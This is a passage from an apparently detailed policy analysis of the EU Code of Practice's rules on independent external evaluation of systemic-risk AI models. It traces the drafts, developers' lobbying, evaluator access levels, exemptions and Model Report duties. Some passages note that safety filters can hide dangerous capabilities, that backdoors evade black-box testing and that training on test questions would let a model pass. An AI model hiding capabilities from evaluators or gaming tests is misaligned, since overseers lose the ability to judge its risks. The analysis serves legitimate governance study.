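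This argument is partly right, since Article 55 does not require providers to hire outsiders for every model. But Microsoft overstated its case when it wrote that the recital "explicitly allows providers to choose". The recital refers to testing "as appropriate" and does not mention a choice by the provider. "As appropriate" could equally be a standard by which the AI Office or a court judges the provider's decision. If so, external testing is optional in some cases and necessary in others, and the code's drafters could reasonably specify when it is necessary, because the code is meant to make vague duties concrete.

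Microsoft had also taken a strict view of recitals two months earlier, when its February paper asked for the removal of copyright requirements that "conflate recitals of the AI Act with enforceable obligations". In the joint paper, developers objected to commitments that would incorporate "non-binding recitals". The orthodox view is that recitals are not binding, and Microsoft can hold it and still cite Recital 114 as an aid to interpretation. But if recitals are not binding, they also cannot give developers a right to forgo outside evaluators.

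The dispute then depends on what "state of the art" means in Article 55, which changes with practice. As outside testing becomes more common, purely internal testing becomes harder to defend as state of the art. Microsoft said that companies already gave selected assessors access, which suggests that practice was moving toward outside testing, though it also called the norms "still-evolving".

Another reply is that the code is voluntary. The developers' best response is that the AI Office may use it as a benchmark for everyone, which would make a voluntary measure the minimum in practice. This explains why developers fought over the wording, but it doesn't show that the drafters exceeded their powers. The benchmark would only be a starting point, and a developer could still argue that its internal tests were good enough.

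Google made a weaker version of the argument, that mandatory third-party assessment contradicts the Act's risk-based approach. A risk-based law sets stricter duties for greater risks, and the disputed measures applied only to models with systemic risk, the most dangerous class. Extra scrutiny for those models seems consistent with that approach.

Google's case would be stronger if it meant that models within this class differ. A tenth model with roughly the same capabilities as nine already tested may not need as much scrutiny as the first. The joint paper's criterion of additional risk reflects this idea, and the final code contains a related exemption. But this argument concerns how far the duty should extend, and someone who accepts it can still require external evaluation for a model that is more dangerous than its predecessors.

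These are all questions of legal interpretation, so evidence about evaluators or release schedules could not settle them. Only the EU's courts could give final answers.

### Are there too few qualified evaluators?

Microsoft wrote that "expert external assessors of model-level systemic risks are few", and Google warned of bottlenecks. Neither company gave a number in these short papers, and neither did the trade associations. Somebody could check Microsoft's claim by counting the assessors and asking how many evaluations they can handle in a year.

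The claim is still plausible. An evaluator testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon needs biologists, AI specialists and a secure way to handle dangerous information. Few organisations have all three. But whether this creates a bottleneck also depends on demand, and with 5 to 15 developers in scope, a few good evaluators might be enough.

The developers pointed out in the joint paper that more and more models would pass the 10^25 threshold, and the drafters shared that worry. If the Commission did not change the threshold, evaluators could have more work than they could handle. But requiring external evaluation would also give evaluators steady demand, which they cannot count on while developers are free to choose when to hire them, and that would give more people a reason to enter the field. Nobody could know in early 2025 which effect would be larger, so much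 of the disagreement was about whether to wait until there were enough evaluators or to create the demand first.

Microsoft also argued that the science of evaluation was immature and that nobody had established how to check the validity of external tests. This is fair, but it applies to internal tests too. Outsiders and employees work with largely the same benchmarks and red-teaming methods. If those methods are unreliable, the results depend more on the judgement of the people who use them, so it matters more that some of those people do not work for the developer.

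eco's point that developers have the expertise themselves is probably true of the largest ones. But the main reason for external evaluation is independence from a company that wants to release its model. eco's answer to this was that developers want to reduce risks in their own interest. They do, up to a point, but much of the harm from a systemic risk would fall on people outside the company, so a developer's own interest can justify less caution than the public would want.

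In their joint paper, the developers conceded that some assessments require information sensitive for national security that a company may not have. Government bodies are the most likely to hold such information, so for those risks an outside evaluator may be better qualified than the developer's own staff.

A real shortage of qualified evaluators would justify an exception for a developer that has searched seriously and found nobody suitable, which is what Microsoft's third condition provides. That argument doesn't support the other two conditions, which would let a developer decline external assessment even when several qualified evaluators were available.

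### Does access endanger secrets and security?

EU law protects trade secrets, and the weights of a leading model are plainly worth stealing. This argument also depends on the prediction that outside evaluators would make a theft or leak appreciably more likely. In these papers, neither the developers nor eco gave an example of an evaluator who had leaked a secret or lost control of a model.

The danger depends on how access works in practice. An evaluator can examine a model's internals without taking a copy of the weights, for instance by working on the developer's own computers under supervision. Microsoft mentioned security and confidentiality restrictions when it described how companies already worked with selected assessors, so at least some developers had found arrangements they considered safe enough. The joint paper's demand that evaluators maintain strong security is reasonable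 because it would make access less dangerous, but that also weakens the case for ruling out white-box access altogether.

Access through an API alone is safer for the developer but less informative for the evaluator, who sees only what the model does under conditions set by the developer. Safety filters may block a dangerous request before the model answers it. The evaluator may then be unable to tell whether the model lacks a dangerous ability or the filters are hiding it. If they are hiding it, someone who bypasses the filters would get a different result. Researchers have published work on how much deeper access improves an evaluation, and that work bears on the final code.

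The developers were inconsistent about security in their joint paper. They warned that deep access for evaluators could conflict with the security provisions in Measure 12 of the draft, but they also asked the chairs to remove two of those provisions, one on protecting stored model weights and one on controlling access to them. They argued that existing law already covered the matter. If so, the conflict they warned about would be with existing law, and they did not explain what that conflict was.

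Developers also asked that evaluators not publish results, but results need not contain secrets. An evaluator can report that a model gave substantial help with a dangerous task without describing the help or the model's design. The developers said publication could discourage cooperation. This is a serious concern where cooperation is voluntary, since a company can stop working with an evaluator who embarrasses it. If a code required external evaluation, developers would have less freedom to do this, but they could still choose a more discreet evaluator.

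### Does outside testing delay releases?

Developers hardly made this argument openly in these papers. Google came closest when it used the word "bottlenecks", but it did not explain whether it meant a queue for evaluators, a late release or both. The concern is understandable because developers compete to release new models, and a few weeks of waiting can matter commercially.

Supporters of external evaluation can reply that outsiders and internal teams can test a model at the same time, and that assessments after release, which Microsoft also wanted to make optional, would not delay a launch. But developers often keep changing a model until shortly before release, so an evaluator who starts early may test a different version from the one the public gets. Testing the final version thoroughly takes time that the company would rather not spend.

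Some delay is also intended. If evaluators find that a model can do something dangerous, the company should postpone the release until it has dealt with the problem. The delay that developers can fairly complain about is the wait for models that turn out to be safe. This wait can be measured, and companies that already worked with outside assessors must have had some idea of how long it was, but they gave no figures in these papers.

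Microsoft instead emphasised that mandatory external assessment would use up "limited risk management resources without clear value towards regulatory outcomes". The engineers who set up access for evaluators and answer their questions might otherwise be running the company's own safety tests. If the evaluators add little, external assessment could even make the model less safe. This is the developers' best practical argument, but it depends on external evaluators adding little, and the only evidence Microsoft gave for that was that the field is young.

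Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI a few months earlier, wrote in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that compliance with the most intensive requirements was "(mostly) feasible for big companies", though he added that this did not mean all was well. He was writing about those requirements in general, so his judgement only indirectly supports the provision on external evaluation.

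A small company that trained a model with systemic risk would have less money and fewer staff to support evaluators, but the developers' proposals would not have helped it much. Both the joint paper and Microsoft's April paper tied external assessment to a lack of internal expertise, which is more likely in a small company than in Google or Microsoft. Under those proposals, the code would have encouraged the companies least able to afford outside evaluators to hire them, without encouraging the largest companies to do the same.

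## How the external evaluation provision changed from draft to draft

The chairs narrowed the external evaluation provision between November and December 2024, made it stricter in March 2025 and narrowed it again in the final text of July 2025. Most of the developers' papers discussed above date from the period between the second draft and shortly after the third. Comparing the papers with the drafts shows which requests the chairs met and which exemptions they had written before the companies asked for them.

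The provision is Measure 17 in the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), Commitment 16 in its *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) and Commitment II.11 in its *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

| | November 2024 (Measure 17) | December 2024 (Commitment 16) | March 2025 (Commitment II.11) | July 2025 (final code) |
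|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty or encouragement | Duty to ensure "sufficient" testing before release; after release, duty to enable it "as appropriate" | Before release, duty only for risks that meet one of two conditions; general duty after release | Before release, duty for all identified risks unless the model is exempt; general duty after release | Duty, unless an exemption applies |
| Before or after release | Both | Both | Both | Both |
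| What outsiders assess | Capabilities and safeguards, possibly also the developer's evidence and reports | Relevant parts of the risk assessment | Every identified systemic risk, including through model evaluations | The model, for each identified systemic risk |
| Access they receive | Enough time, access and computing power | Sufficient access, time and resources; "non-restrictive" access after release | What the assessment needs, with white-box access case by case; API access after release | After release, the most capable versions, their reasoning traces and versions with minimal safeguards |
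| Qualifications | "Appropriate" evaluators, not defined | Expertise, security and safeguards for independence, or AI Office recognition | Expertise, security and a promise of confidentiality, or AI Office recognition | Qualified and independent of the developer |
| Exemptions | None specified | Risks that meet neither condition; no qualified assessor found | Safely derived models; similarly safe or safer models; no qualified assessor found | Similarly safe or safer models, judged risk by risk; no qualified evaluator found |
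| What is reported | Results of the risk assessment and of a review, external for severe risks | External assessments, choice of assessor, any disagreement | Available external reports or the reason for having none; choice of assessor | Risk assessment in the Model Report, with a public summary |

### November 2024: a broad duty with open questions

Measure 17 of the first draft would have required signatories to "enable meaningful independent expert risk and mitigation assessment" throughout a model's life, as appropriate and especially for the most severe risks. Sub-Measure 17.1 was firmer, requiring them to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", and named the AI Office as one possible tester. After a model's release, signatories would only have had to enable independent testing, for example by giving researchers access and promising not to retaliate against legitimate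 work.

The chairs also gave qualified third parties the job of validating key evaluation results, especially for severe risks, and searching for unknown dangers through open-ended red-teaming. But the draft did not specify how much testing was enough or who counted as an appropriate evaluator, so a company could have argued that a week's work by a consultancy with close ties to it was sufficient.

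The chairs printed questions for participants next to the measures. They asked when external assessment before release would be "counterproductive or unnecessary", and how the code should allow for "the current immaturity of the industry", meaning the outside evaluation industry. The chairs had therefore raised the shortage of outside evaluators before developers submitted comments on any draft.

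They had also begun to call for less scrutiny of models that resembled existing ones. In the introduction to the systemic-risk rules, they saw less need for comprehensive measures when a new model would probably have the same high-impact capabilities as models that companies had already deployed safely. Sub-Measure 10.2 allowed a shallower evaluation if people already knew how very similar models behaved. The later exemption for similarly safe models rests on the same idea, although neither of these passages exempted a model from external testing.

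### December 2024: outsiders only for some risks

Five weeks later the general duty to have models tested before release was gone. Under Measure 16.1 of the second draft, signatories had to bring in outsiders only for risks that met at least one of two conditions:

- The developer could not provide enough evidence that the model posed no additional risk beyond systemic-risk models already on the EU market.
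- The developer lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself.

Meeting one condition was enough to require external assessors. A company with a large safety team would therefore still have needed them for a model with dangerous new abilities, and a company without biologists would have needed them for biological risks even if its model was unremarkable. If a signatory searched in good faith and found no qualified assessor, it could rely on its own assessment and justify this in the Model Report.

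For the risks that remained covered, the draft now listed the qualifications evaluators needed, including safeguards for their independence such as conflict-of-interest policies. It also added requirements for developers, who had to give evaluators sufficient access, information, time and resources, keep no record of the evaluators' experiments and let them report results independently. A developer that disagreed with an evaluator's conclusions had to specify the disagreement in its Model Report.

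The parts that developers later called a "red line" were less demanding than their joint paper implied. Measure 10.9 committed signatories to "working towards" grey-box and white-box access for more evaluators, after weighing the benefits and drawbacks for security, but it did not guarantee any particular evaluator access to the weights. "Non-restrictive" access applied to models already released, and evaluators had to follow rules of engagement and safeguards against misuse.

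After releasing a closed model, developers also had to create a safe harbour, a promise not to penalise outside researchers for testing the model in good faith. The chairs' proposed indicators of success included giving researchers access within 30 days of a formal request and letting them publish their findings 60 days after notifying the company.

The chairs called the new Measure 16.1 "a direct response to feedback received from multiple stakeholder groups". Some participants had wanted stricter requirements, and others had wanted the measure to be purely voluntary. Developers in particular had worried that the evaluation industry was too young, that external assessment might be unnecessary and burdensome, and that the measure could in effect become a pre-approval system. Other participants had strongly defended mandatory testing before release.

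The chairs hoped to address both sides' concerns by defining when external assessors were needed, and they considered the result consistent with Recital 114. They evidently read the recital's "as appropriate" as a standard that the code could spell out. To calm fears of pre-approval, they pointed out that the Model Report was due only at release and that developers didn't have to follow an assessor's recommendations. They mainly added detail to the measure on testing after release, because it had drawn few objections.

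### March 2025: a stricter duty with practical concessions

In the third draft, the chairs reversed the default. Measure II.11.1 required external assessment before release for every systemic risk the developer had identified. It exempted models that were "safely derived", meaning built from a model that already counted as safe, and models that were "similarly safe as or safer than" a reference model.

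The reference model had to be on the market and have no known material safety or security flaws. It also had to have gone through the code's risk management process or been on the market before 2 May 2025. Finally, the developer had to know enough about the model's design and safeguards. The draft treated this condition as met for the developer's own models and for fully open-source ones, but a rival's closed model would rarely have met it. The December draft had let a developer compare its model with any systemic-risk model on the EU market.

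The new model then had to match the reference closely. It could not introduce new risk scenarios, add capabilities or modalities (kinds of input and output, such as images), or score higher on any relevant benchmark. Companies build flagship models to outperform their previous ones, so a new flagship would normally have failed this test and needed external assessment. The exemption suited smaller or cheaper versions of existing models.

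However, a reference model released before 2 May 2025 did not need to have gone through the code's process, so a developer could have exempted a new model from external evaluation by comparing it with one that no outsider had tested.

In December, a developer that found no qualified assessor only had to explain the absence of an assessment. Now it had to have searched properly, for instance with a public call open for at least two weeks, and it had to treat the missing assessment as a source of additional risk and uncertainty when deciding whether the model was acceptable.

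Measure II.4.11 set common rules for internal and external evaluation teams. Several members of each team had to have relevant research or engineering experience, three years of applied work in the field, or experience developing a published or widely used evaluation. Where necessary, developers had to let teams fine-tune the model (train it further), see its chain-of-thought reasoning and use a version without safeguards. Developers had to provide the lowest level of access that still allowed rigorous work, and decide case by case whether this included white-box access. The chairs suggested that 20 business days would be enough for most evaluations.

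The rules on testing after release also became more demanding in some respects. Measure II.11.2 required a research programme with free API credits for non-commercial researchers, who could also apply to study model versions without certain safeguards. The December draft had called only for access to deployed models. Researchers could publish after at most 30 days' notice, half the period suggested in December, unless disclosure would significantly increase systemic risks.

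The same draft contained several concessions to developers, and the chairs explained most of them:

- The duty to obtain assessments before release would start only on 2 November 2025, because stakeholders still doubted that there were enough evaluators.
- Developers could turn down an evaluator who would not agree to protect confidential information, even if this left them without a qualified one.
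- API access would be sufficient for testing after release, and the word "non-restrictive" disappeared.
- Developers could consolidate the results of outside research in their updated Model Reports.
- The AI Office would not necessarily play any part in assessment before release, and developers could choose their own assessor.

The second concession could have let developers avoid external assessment, because the draft put no limit on the confidentiality terms they could demand. The draft also made two changes without explaining them. It removed safeguards for independence from the list of assessors' qualifications, although it still called the assessors "independent", and it no longer required developers to report where they disagreed with an assessor.

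In March 2025, members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Virkkunen to protest that the third draft had softened a different provision. The draft had moved certain risks, including some to fundamental rights and democracy, to a list that developers did not have to assess. The members objected that a code was narrowing what the legislators had agreed. The same change affected large-scale discrimination. The letter did not concern external evaluation, so it isn't evidence that lobbying weakened that provision, which had just become stricter.

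### July 2025: exemptions risk by risk

In the third draft, the chairs mentioned a fourth, but the next version they published was the final code. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, turned the code's Safety and Security chapter into a template for a company's own policy in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). METR wrote the template as an illustration and warned that it might not fully comply with the code.

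In this template, the developer gives independent evaluators access for each identified systemic risk, unless the model is similarly safe or safer with respect to that risk. Suppose a new model is much better than its predecessor at hacking but no better at biology. Under the March text, the model would have lost its exemption entirely because of the improvement in hacking, and independent evaluators would have had to assess every identified risk. Under the final text, the developer needs independent evaluators for hacking but can claim an exemption for biology.

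This meaningfully reduces what developers have to do. It also brings back a feature of the December draft, which applied its two conditions to each risk separately. A good argument for the change is that biosecurity evaluators are scarce and would learn little from testing a model whose biological abilities haven't changed. The drawback is that the developer first decides, largely from its own tests, that those abilities haven't changed.

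The chairs also narrowed the role of external evaluators. The March draft called for them to carry out "systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations". Under the final code, they evaluate the model, and the developer makes the wider judgement about risk. Signatories can still go without external evaluators if they search and find nobody qualified. However, the chairs kept some of the deeper access they had introduced in March. After release, evaluators are to have access to the most capable versions of the model, their reasoning traces and versions with minimal safeguards.

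### Which requests the chairs granted

The third draft came out within weeks of the developers' February papers. The chairs may never have seen those papers, but the companies could make the same requests in the survey on the second draft and in the workshops.

The chairs refused the developers' main request, which was to make external assessment before release optional in every case. The third draft made it the default for every identified risk. Developers also wanted only "substantial" additional risk to rule out an exemption from external assessment, but under the third draft a single higher score on a relevant benchmark was enough. They wanted evaluators to have only API access before release, but the chairs kept the possibility of deeper access. The chairs also kept the requirement that developers justify their choice of assessor in the Model Report.

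Other requests met with partial success:

- **White-box and grey-box access:** the chairs kept both but told developers to grant no more than a rigorous evaluation required.
- **Resources for evaluators:** the chairs kept the commitments on time, engineering support and computing budgets that Microsoft had objected to, and described them in more detail, although they removed "non-restrictive" access.
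- **Publication:** developers wanted to stop evaluators from publishing. For assessments before release, the chairs accepted that existing confidentiality agreements could limit what the Model Report contained. For research after release, they protected publication.
- **Other ways to involve outsiders:** Microsoft wanted credit for external research, responsible disclosure and bug bounties. The first two became part of Measure II.11.2, and bug bounties appeared among the options for monitoring a released model. None of them replaced assessment before release.

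The developers got what they wanted on trade secrets, API access after release and disagreements with assessors. The last of these seems the most regrettable, because a developer no longer has to explain why it rejected an evaluator's conclusions, though the evaluator's report may still reach the AI Office.

In April, Microsoft again asked that external evaluation not be mandatory, and trade associations also opposed a mandatory rule that spring. The final code still includes a requirement, so the request failed a second time. The code requires even a developer with ample expertise to use external evaluators if its model is riskier than the reference model, which Microsoft's conditions would not have done.

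Google may have gotten more of what it wanted than the rest of the industry. In the final code, the chairs favored testing by outsiders over a full risk assessment by them. If that is what Google meant by its puzzling sentence on independent testing, the chairs partly accepted its position, though they made the testing mandatory. No public evidence connects the change to Google's paper.

### Where Microsoft's conditions came from

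The third draft already had an exemption for similarly safe models and an allowance for developers who found no assessor. Microsoft sent its paper four weeks later, on 8 April 2025, so the conditions in it could not have been the source of the two final exemptions that resemble them.

The second draft, from December 2024, already had all three elements of Microsoft's proposal: additional risk, insufficient expertise and the search for a qualified assessor. The joint paper's two criteria also came from that draft. The chairs had joined additional risk and insufficient expertise with "or", so either one triggered the duty. In both the proposal and the joint paper, the companies kept the chairs' wording but joined the two criteria with "and" and replaced the duty with encouragement. Microsoft also turned the allowance for a failed search into a third condition.

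Developers may still have influenced the original exemptions. The first draft lists "responses from the provider workshop" of October 2024 among its inputs, and developers could have suggested at the workshop that models similar to existing ones needed less scrutiny. No public minutes show whether they did, and the idea is obvious enough that the chairs could have thought of it themselves.

### Did lobbying cause the softening?

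Developers' influence is best documented for the first of the three revisions, from November to December 2024, because the chairs listed developers' concerns among their reasons for the new text. Developers raised these concerns in an official consultation, which is an open form of lobbying. The chairs had already asked in November when external assessment would be unnecessary, so they were considering limits, and developers probably pushed them further in that direction.

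Pressure from developers does not explain the whole history. In March, only weeks after Kaplan's and Walker's public criticism, the chairs extended the duty to every identified risk instead of weakening it again. Developers did obtain practical concessions in the same draft. The chairs usually attributed these to unnamed "stakeholders", but the complaint that evaluators might not protect trade secrets most likely came from developers.

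Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl were judging the third draft when they claimed that lobbying had produced a much weaker code. Whether or not that is true of the code as a whole, it does not describe the external evaluation provision well. The third draft's provision was stricter than the second's and considerably more precise than the first's. It could still be called weaker than the first's, which had no exemption for similar models. But the first draft's duty to ensure "sufficient" testing by "appropriate" evaluators might have required very little in practice.

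The shortage of evaluators is a good alternative explanation for some of the changes. The chairs raised it in November, and in March they gave it as the reason for the grace period. It would also explain the allowance for failed searches. It explains the other concessions less well, because a shortage of evaluators is no reason to stop reporting disagreements with them or to drop safeguards for their independence.

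The chairs' own principle of proportionality explains more of the exemptions. From the first draft on, they wanted measures to be stricter for greater or more uncertain risks and to avoid excessive burdens. An exemption for models that add no risk follows from this principle, whether or not a developer asks for it.

Member states may also have influenced the text. According to a European Commission timeline, the AI Office or the chairs briefed the AI Board on 10 December 2024, nine days before the second draft came out. Any comments the national representatives made there are not public. A ministry could have presented an argument from a company's paper as its own, in which case lobbying and member states' views would not be separate explanations. No public document shows a government doing this for external evaluation.

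Lobbying is a plausible cause of the last revision, between March and July 2025, but there is less evidence for this revision than for the earlier ones. The chairs added notes on their reasons to the second and third drafts, but not to the final code. Developers were still opposing mandatory assessment, the US government had attacked the code and the Commission wanted signatures. Any of these could have led the chairs to apply the exemption risk by risk. The chairs may also have wanted to save evaluators' time for the risks that had grown, and they had already used the same approach in December. Outsiders would need the survey responses on the third draft or the records of the last workshops to tell these explanations apart, and neither is public.

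## What the final code requires of signatories, and when they are exempt

The provision on external evaluation, Appendix 3.5, takes up less than a page of the European Commission's 40-page *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*. Besides testing a model themselves, signatories "will ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" for each systemic risk, unless one of two exemptions applies. The practical effect depends mostly on definitions and measures elsewhere in the chapter.

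### When the duty applies

The duty is part of the code's "full risk assessment". A signatory must complete one before it puts a model on the market, and another if it has reason to think its grounds for accepting the model's risks no longer hold, for instance because the model's capabilities have changed materially. It must also update the assessment every six months for its most capable models. No update is needed if nothing relevant has changed, a more capable model is due within a month, or the model qualifies as similarly safe for every risk. A signatory can reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate, so a six-monthly update doesn't always require another external evaluation.

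Between full assessments, signatories run lighter tests, which can be automated and don't require external evaluators. A developer can therefore train a new model and use it internally before any external evaluator sees it, although worrying results from the lighter tests can lead to an earlier full assessment.

The signatory makes the final judgement about risk, so the evaluators have no veto. But it must take their results into account, and it may not release a model whose risks it judges unacceptable.

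### Who counts as an independent, qualified evaluator

The glossary defines "independent external" as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory or its affiliates. An evaluator must also reach its conclusions free from the signatory's control, with contract terms and conflict-of-interest policies to protect that freedom. The March draft did not include such safeguards in its list of qualifications.

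An independent evaluator counts as adequately qualified if it has:

- significant expertise in the risk in question, and skill and experience in evaluating models;
- appropriate information security;
- agreed to protect commercially confidential information, if it needs access to any.

The March draft expected members of evaluation teams to have credentials such as three years' work in the field. The final code treats these credentials only as signs of expertise, so a team could include capable people who have none of them.

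Under the code, the signatory decides which evaluators are qualified, chooses among them and explains its choice to the AI Office in the Model Report. Nobody accredits evaluators. The AI Office has held a workshop on what makes an evaluator qualified and published a report, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

The code also doesn't specify who pays for evaluations before release. The developer often will, and it is unclear how much money creates "financial dependence". One fee among many probably doesn't, but a small firm that earns most of its income from one developer would have trouble calling itself independent.

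Evaluators depend on developers for access to the next model as well as for money. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that this may put implicit pressure on them to avoid findings or disclosures that could jeopardize future access. The code's ban on control over an evaluator's conclusions doesn't remove this pressure, because a developer can hire someone else next time. The AI Office could help by using the explanations in the Model Reports to compare a signatory's choices over several models and notice when it stopped using a critical evaluator.

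### Access, information and time

Appendix 3.4 requires signatories to give evaluators adequate access to the model. Where appropriate, this includes its chain-of-thought reasoning and a version with as few safeguards as possible. It can also include activations (the model's internal signals as it processes text), gradients (which show how small changes to the model would alter its output) and logits (the raw scores the model gives to each possible next word or word fragment). Signatories must weigh the security risks of such access and take precautions. They may also run background checks on outsiders who could access the weights of an unreleased model.

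Signatories must also give evaluators the information that the risk and type of test call for, such as the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model), relevant training data and past test results. They must provide enough computing power and engineering support, and they may not store or analyse evaluators' inputs or the model's responses without express permission. This restriction matters because a developer that saw the test questions could train the model to pass.

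The code keeps the March draft's figure of 20 business days as an example of a suitable minimum for most evaluations. A signatory could defend a shorter test by showing that the evaluators had enough time to design, run and analyse it competently. A new method might need much longer.

These conditions largely determine how much an evaluator can find. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on this and sorts model access into three levels.

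In their joint paper, developers had asked for black-box access, which lets evaluators send a model questions and read its answers. If evaluators also get a version without safety training, they can start to distinguish a model that refuses to help from one that can't. But they can try only a tiny share of the possible questions, so the result depends heavily on how good they are at asking. Charnock and colleagues add that such methods have proved unreliable for detecting backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only in response to a particular trigger.

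Grey-box access, a partial view of a model's internals, helps evaluators find rare behaviour. Suppose a model produces a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who only samples answers could easily miss it, but one who can see the model's output probabilities can estimate how likely that answer is without waiting for it to appear. Evaluators can also fine-tune the model on their own data, which can bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed.

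Full white-box access has uncovered harmful behaviours that evaluators missed when they only questioned the model, though most of this evidence comes from models with openly available weights. According to Charnock and colleagues, no external evaluator had yet piloted such access on a closed model, so nobody knows how much more it would reveal about the leading commercial models.

Evaluators also need enough time and information. With three weeks or less, they can usually find only the obvious problems, because they have no time to build new tests or repeat failed ones. External evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. More time cannot fully make up for shallow access, because some flaws are very hard to find from outside.

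Developers have an interest in deeper access too, since a rushed evaluator can also raise a false alarm. But deeper access takes staff time, and probabilities in the output can reveal details of a model's design. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, has drawn up a matrix of types of access and their risks. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of the risks by keeping the weights on their own servers and using safeguards that are routine in other industries.

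They also tried to work out which level of access the code requires. Its glossary allows "appropriate" measures to follow best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. They matched best practice with black-box access, the state of the art with grey-box access, and more innovative measures with white-box access. On their reading, the minimum is black-box access for 20 business days, including access to a version without safeguards, and this might suit a minor update. Grey-box access would suit a model with significantly greater capabilities, and they consider it "clearly within reach" for the leading developers.

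This is the authors' interpretation, based on what companies have made public, and they acknowledge that others could read the code differently. One author, Tlaie, works at Pour Demain, which took part in the debate over the code. But the code's text gives some support to a demanding reading. According to its opening recitals, signatories will often need to use at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A developer that offered only black-box access to a much more capable model would have to explain why that was enough.

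### Access for outside researchers after release

Signatories must give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators, free of charge, the deeper access that the chairs kept for released models. They can provide it through an API, on their own premises or hardware, or by publishing the weights. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reported that in July 2026 the AI Office discussed with signatories how information on a model's real-world use could complement pre-release tests.

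Signatories must publish their criteria for selecting applicants, but they set those criteria themselves and decide how many evaluators are adequate. A cautious developer could admit only a few evaluators and still claim to comply.

Admitted researchers have better protection than evaluators who test a model before release. A signatory may not retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing the model or publishing what they find. In return, they must follow the signatory's disclosure procedure and avoid deliberately disrupting the service, misusing personal data, endangering public safety or using their findings as a threat. The signatory can delay publication by at most 30 business days (about six weeks), except in rare cases, such as when publishing a finding would materially increase the risk.

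### What the Model Report must contain

The signatory sends its Model Report to the AI Office by the time it releases the model. On external evaluation, the report must contain:

- whether and how the evaluators' input informed the decision to release the model;
- what access and resources the evaluators received, unless they tell the AI Office this themselves;
- any available reports by the evaluators, as far as confidentiality obligations allow;
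- why the signatory chose these evaluators, with reference to the qualification criteria;
- if no external evaluator took part, how the signatory met the conditions for an exemption;
- if it relies on similarity to another model, why both models meet the criteria.

The chairs dropped the rule on disagreements in March, but the item on the release decision partly makes up for it. A signatory doesn't have to answer an evaluator's criticisms one by one, but if it overruled them, it could hardly describe how they informed its decision without saying so.

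A confidentiality agreement can keep an evaluator's report out of the Model Report. The AI Office should still receive the findings, because signatories must separately include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks. But it would get them in the developer's words, without the evaluator's account of what went wrong or went untested for lack of time.

Two provisions weaken the reporting requirement. If the AI Office considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, it can accept a shorter interim report at release and the rest up to 15 business days later. The interim report must give the reasons for releasing the model but need not include the evaluators' reports, so the AI Office might not receive those until three weeks after the public has started using the model.

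The other problem is the wording. The code requires a justification if "no independent external evaluator was involved", so a developer that found an evaluator for cyberattacks but none for biological weapons could argue that it owes no explanation for biological weapons. The AI Office would have a good answer, because the duty applies to each risk and the code says it should be interpreted in line with its purpose, but clearer wording would have avoided the argument.

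The public learns much less, because signatories have to publish a summary of the Model Report only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. The summary must describe the results and safeguards at a high level but need not mention whether outsiders tested the model. Signatories don't have to publish a summary for a similarly safe or safer model.

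### The exemption for similarly safe or safer models

A signatory can skip external evaluation of a risk if the model is as safe as an existing "safe reference model" with regard to that risk. The reference model must meet these conditions:

- **History:** it was on the market before the code's publication in July 2025, or it has been through a full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its Model Report.
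- **Knowledge:** the signatory knows enough about its design, capabilities and safeguards. The code assumes this for the signatory's own models, and for others only if the signatory has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the weights.
- **No warning signs:** the signatory has no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The signatory then compares the new model with the reference model:

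- **Scenarios:** it does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- **Benchmarks:** on relevant, state-of-the-art "light-weight" benchmarks, the new model scores no higher, within a negligible margin of error. The signatory may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
- **Architecture and other features:** it knows of no difference in design, capabilities, behaviour, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to expect an increase.

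If information is missing or measurements are imprecise, the signatory must allow a wide enough safety margin. If the reference model later loses its safe status, for example because someone discovers a serious flaw, the signatory has six months to find another reference model or do the assessments it skipped. The code does not require the signatory to withdraw the new model in the meantime.

The signatory makes all of these judgements. The AI Office receives the justification with the Model Report and can challenge it, but doesn't approve the exemption beforehand. How often the Office challenges these justifications will depend partly on its staffing. In their statement on the Future of Life Institute's website, the chairs and vice-chairs supported a proposal to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people, and urged the Office to keep issuing guidance on how to comply.

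The condition on the reference model's history seems the weakest part of the exemption. As in the March draft, an older model can serve as a reference even if no outsider tested it, and a later model can too if its developer found no evaluator. If the developer underestimated the reference model's abilities, it could easily make the same mistake about a similar model, particularly if the same team used the same tests.

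Small increases could also add up. A developer might compare each version only with the one before and dismiss each improvement as minor, until the latest version was considerably more dangerous than the last one that outsiders tested. The code doesn't clearly prevent this. The AI Office could insist that a model exempted from part of the full assessment hasn't completed it and so can't serve as a reference, but a developer could reply that the model has completed every part that the code required.

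### The exemption for failing to find an evaluator

A signatory may also go without external evaluation if it fails to appoint a qualified evaluator despite searching early and promptly notifying any evaluators it identified. The code's example of a proper search is a public call open for 20 business days. A developer that followed the code's suggested periods for both the search and the test would need to start at least eight weeks before release.

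If the search fails, the signatory has to take into account "the potential additional uncertainty" when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The code already requires a safety margin in that decision, and the natural response is to widen it. For example, if internal tests put a model just below the level at which the developer would add safeguards, the developer could add them anyway or limit the release to vetted customers. But the code does not require any of these responses, and a signatory could acknowledge the uncertainty in a paragraph and release the model as planned.

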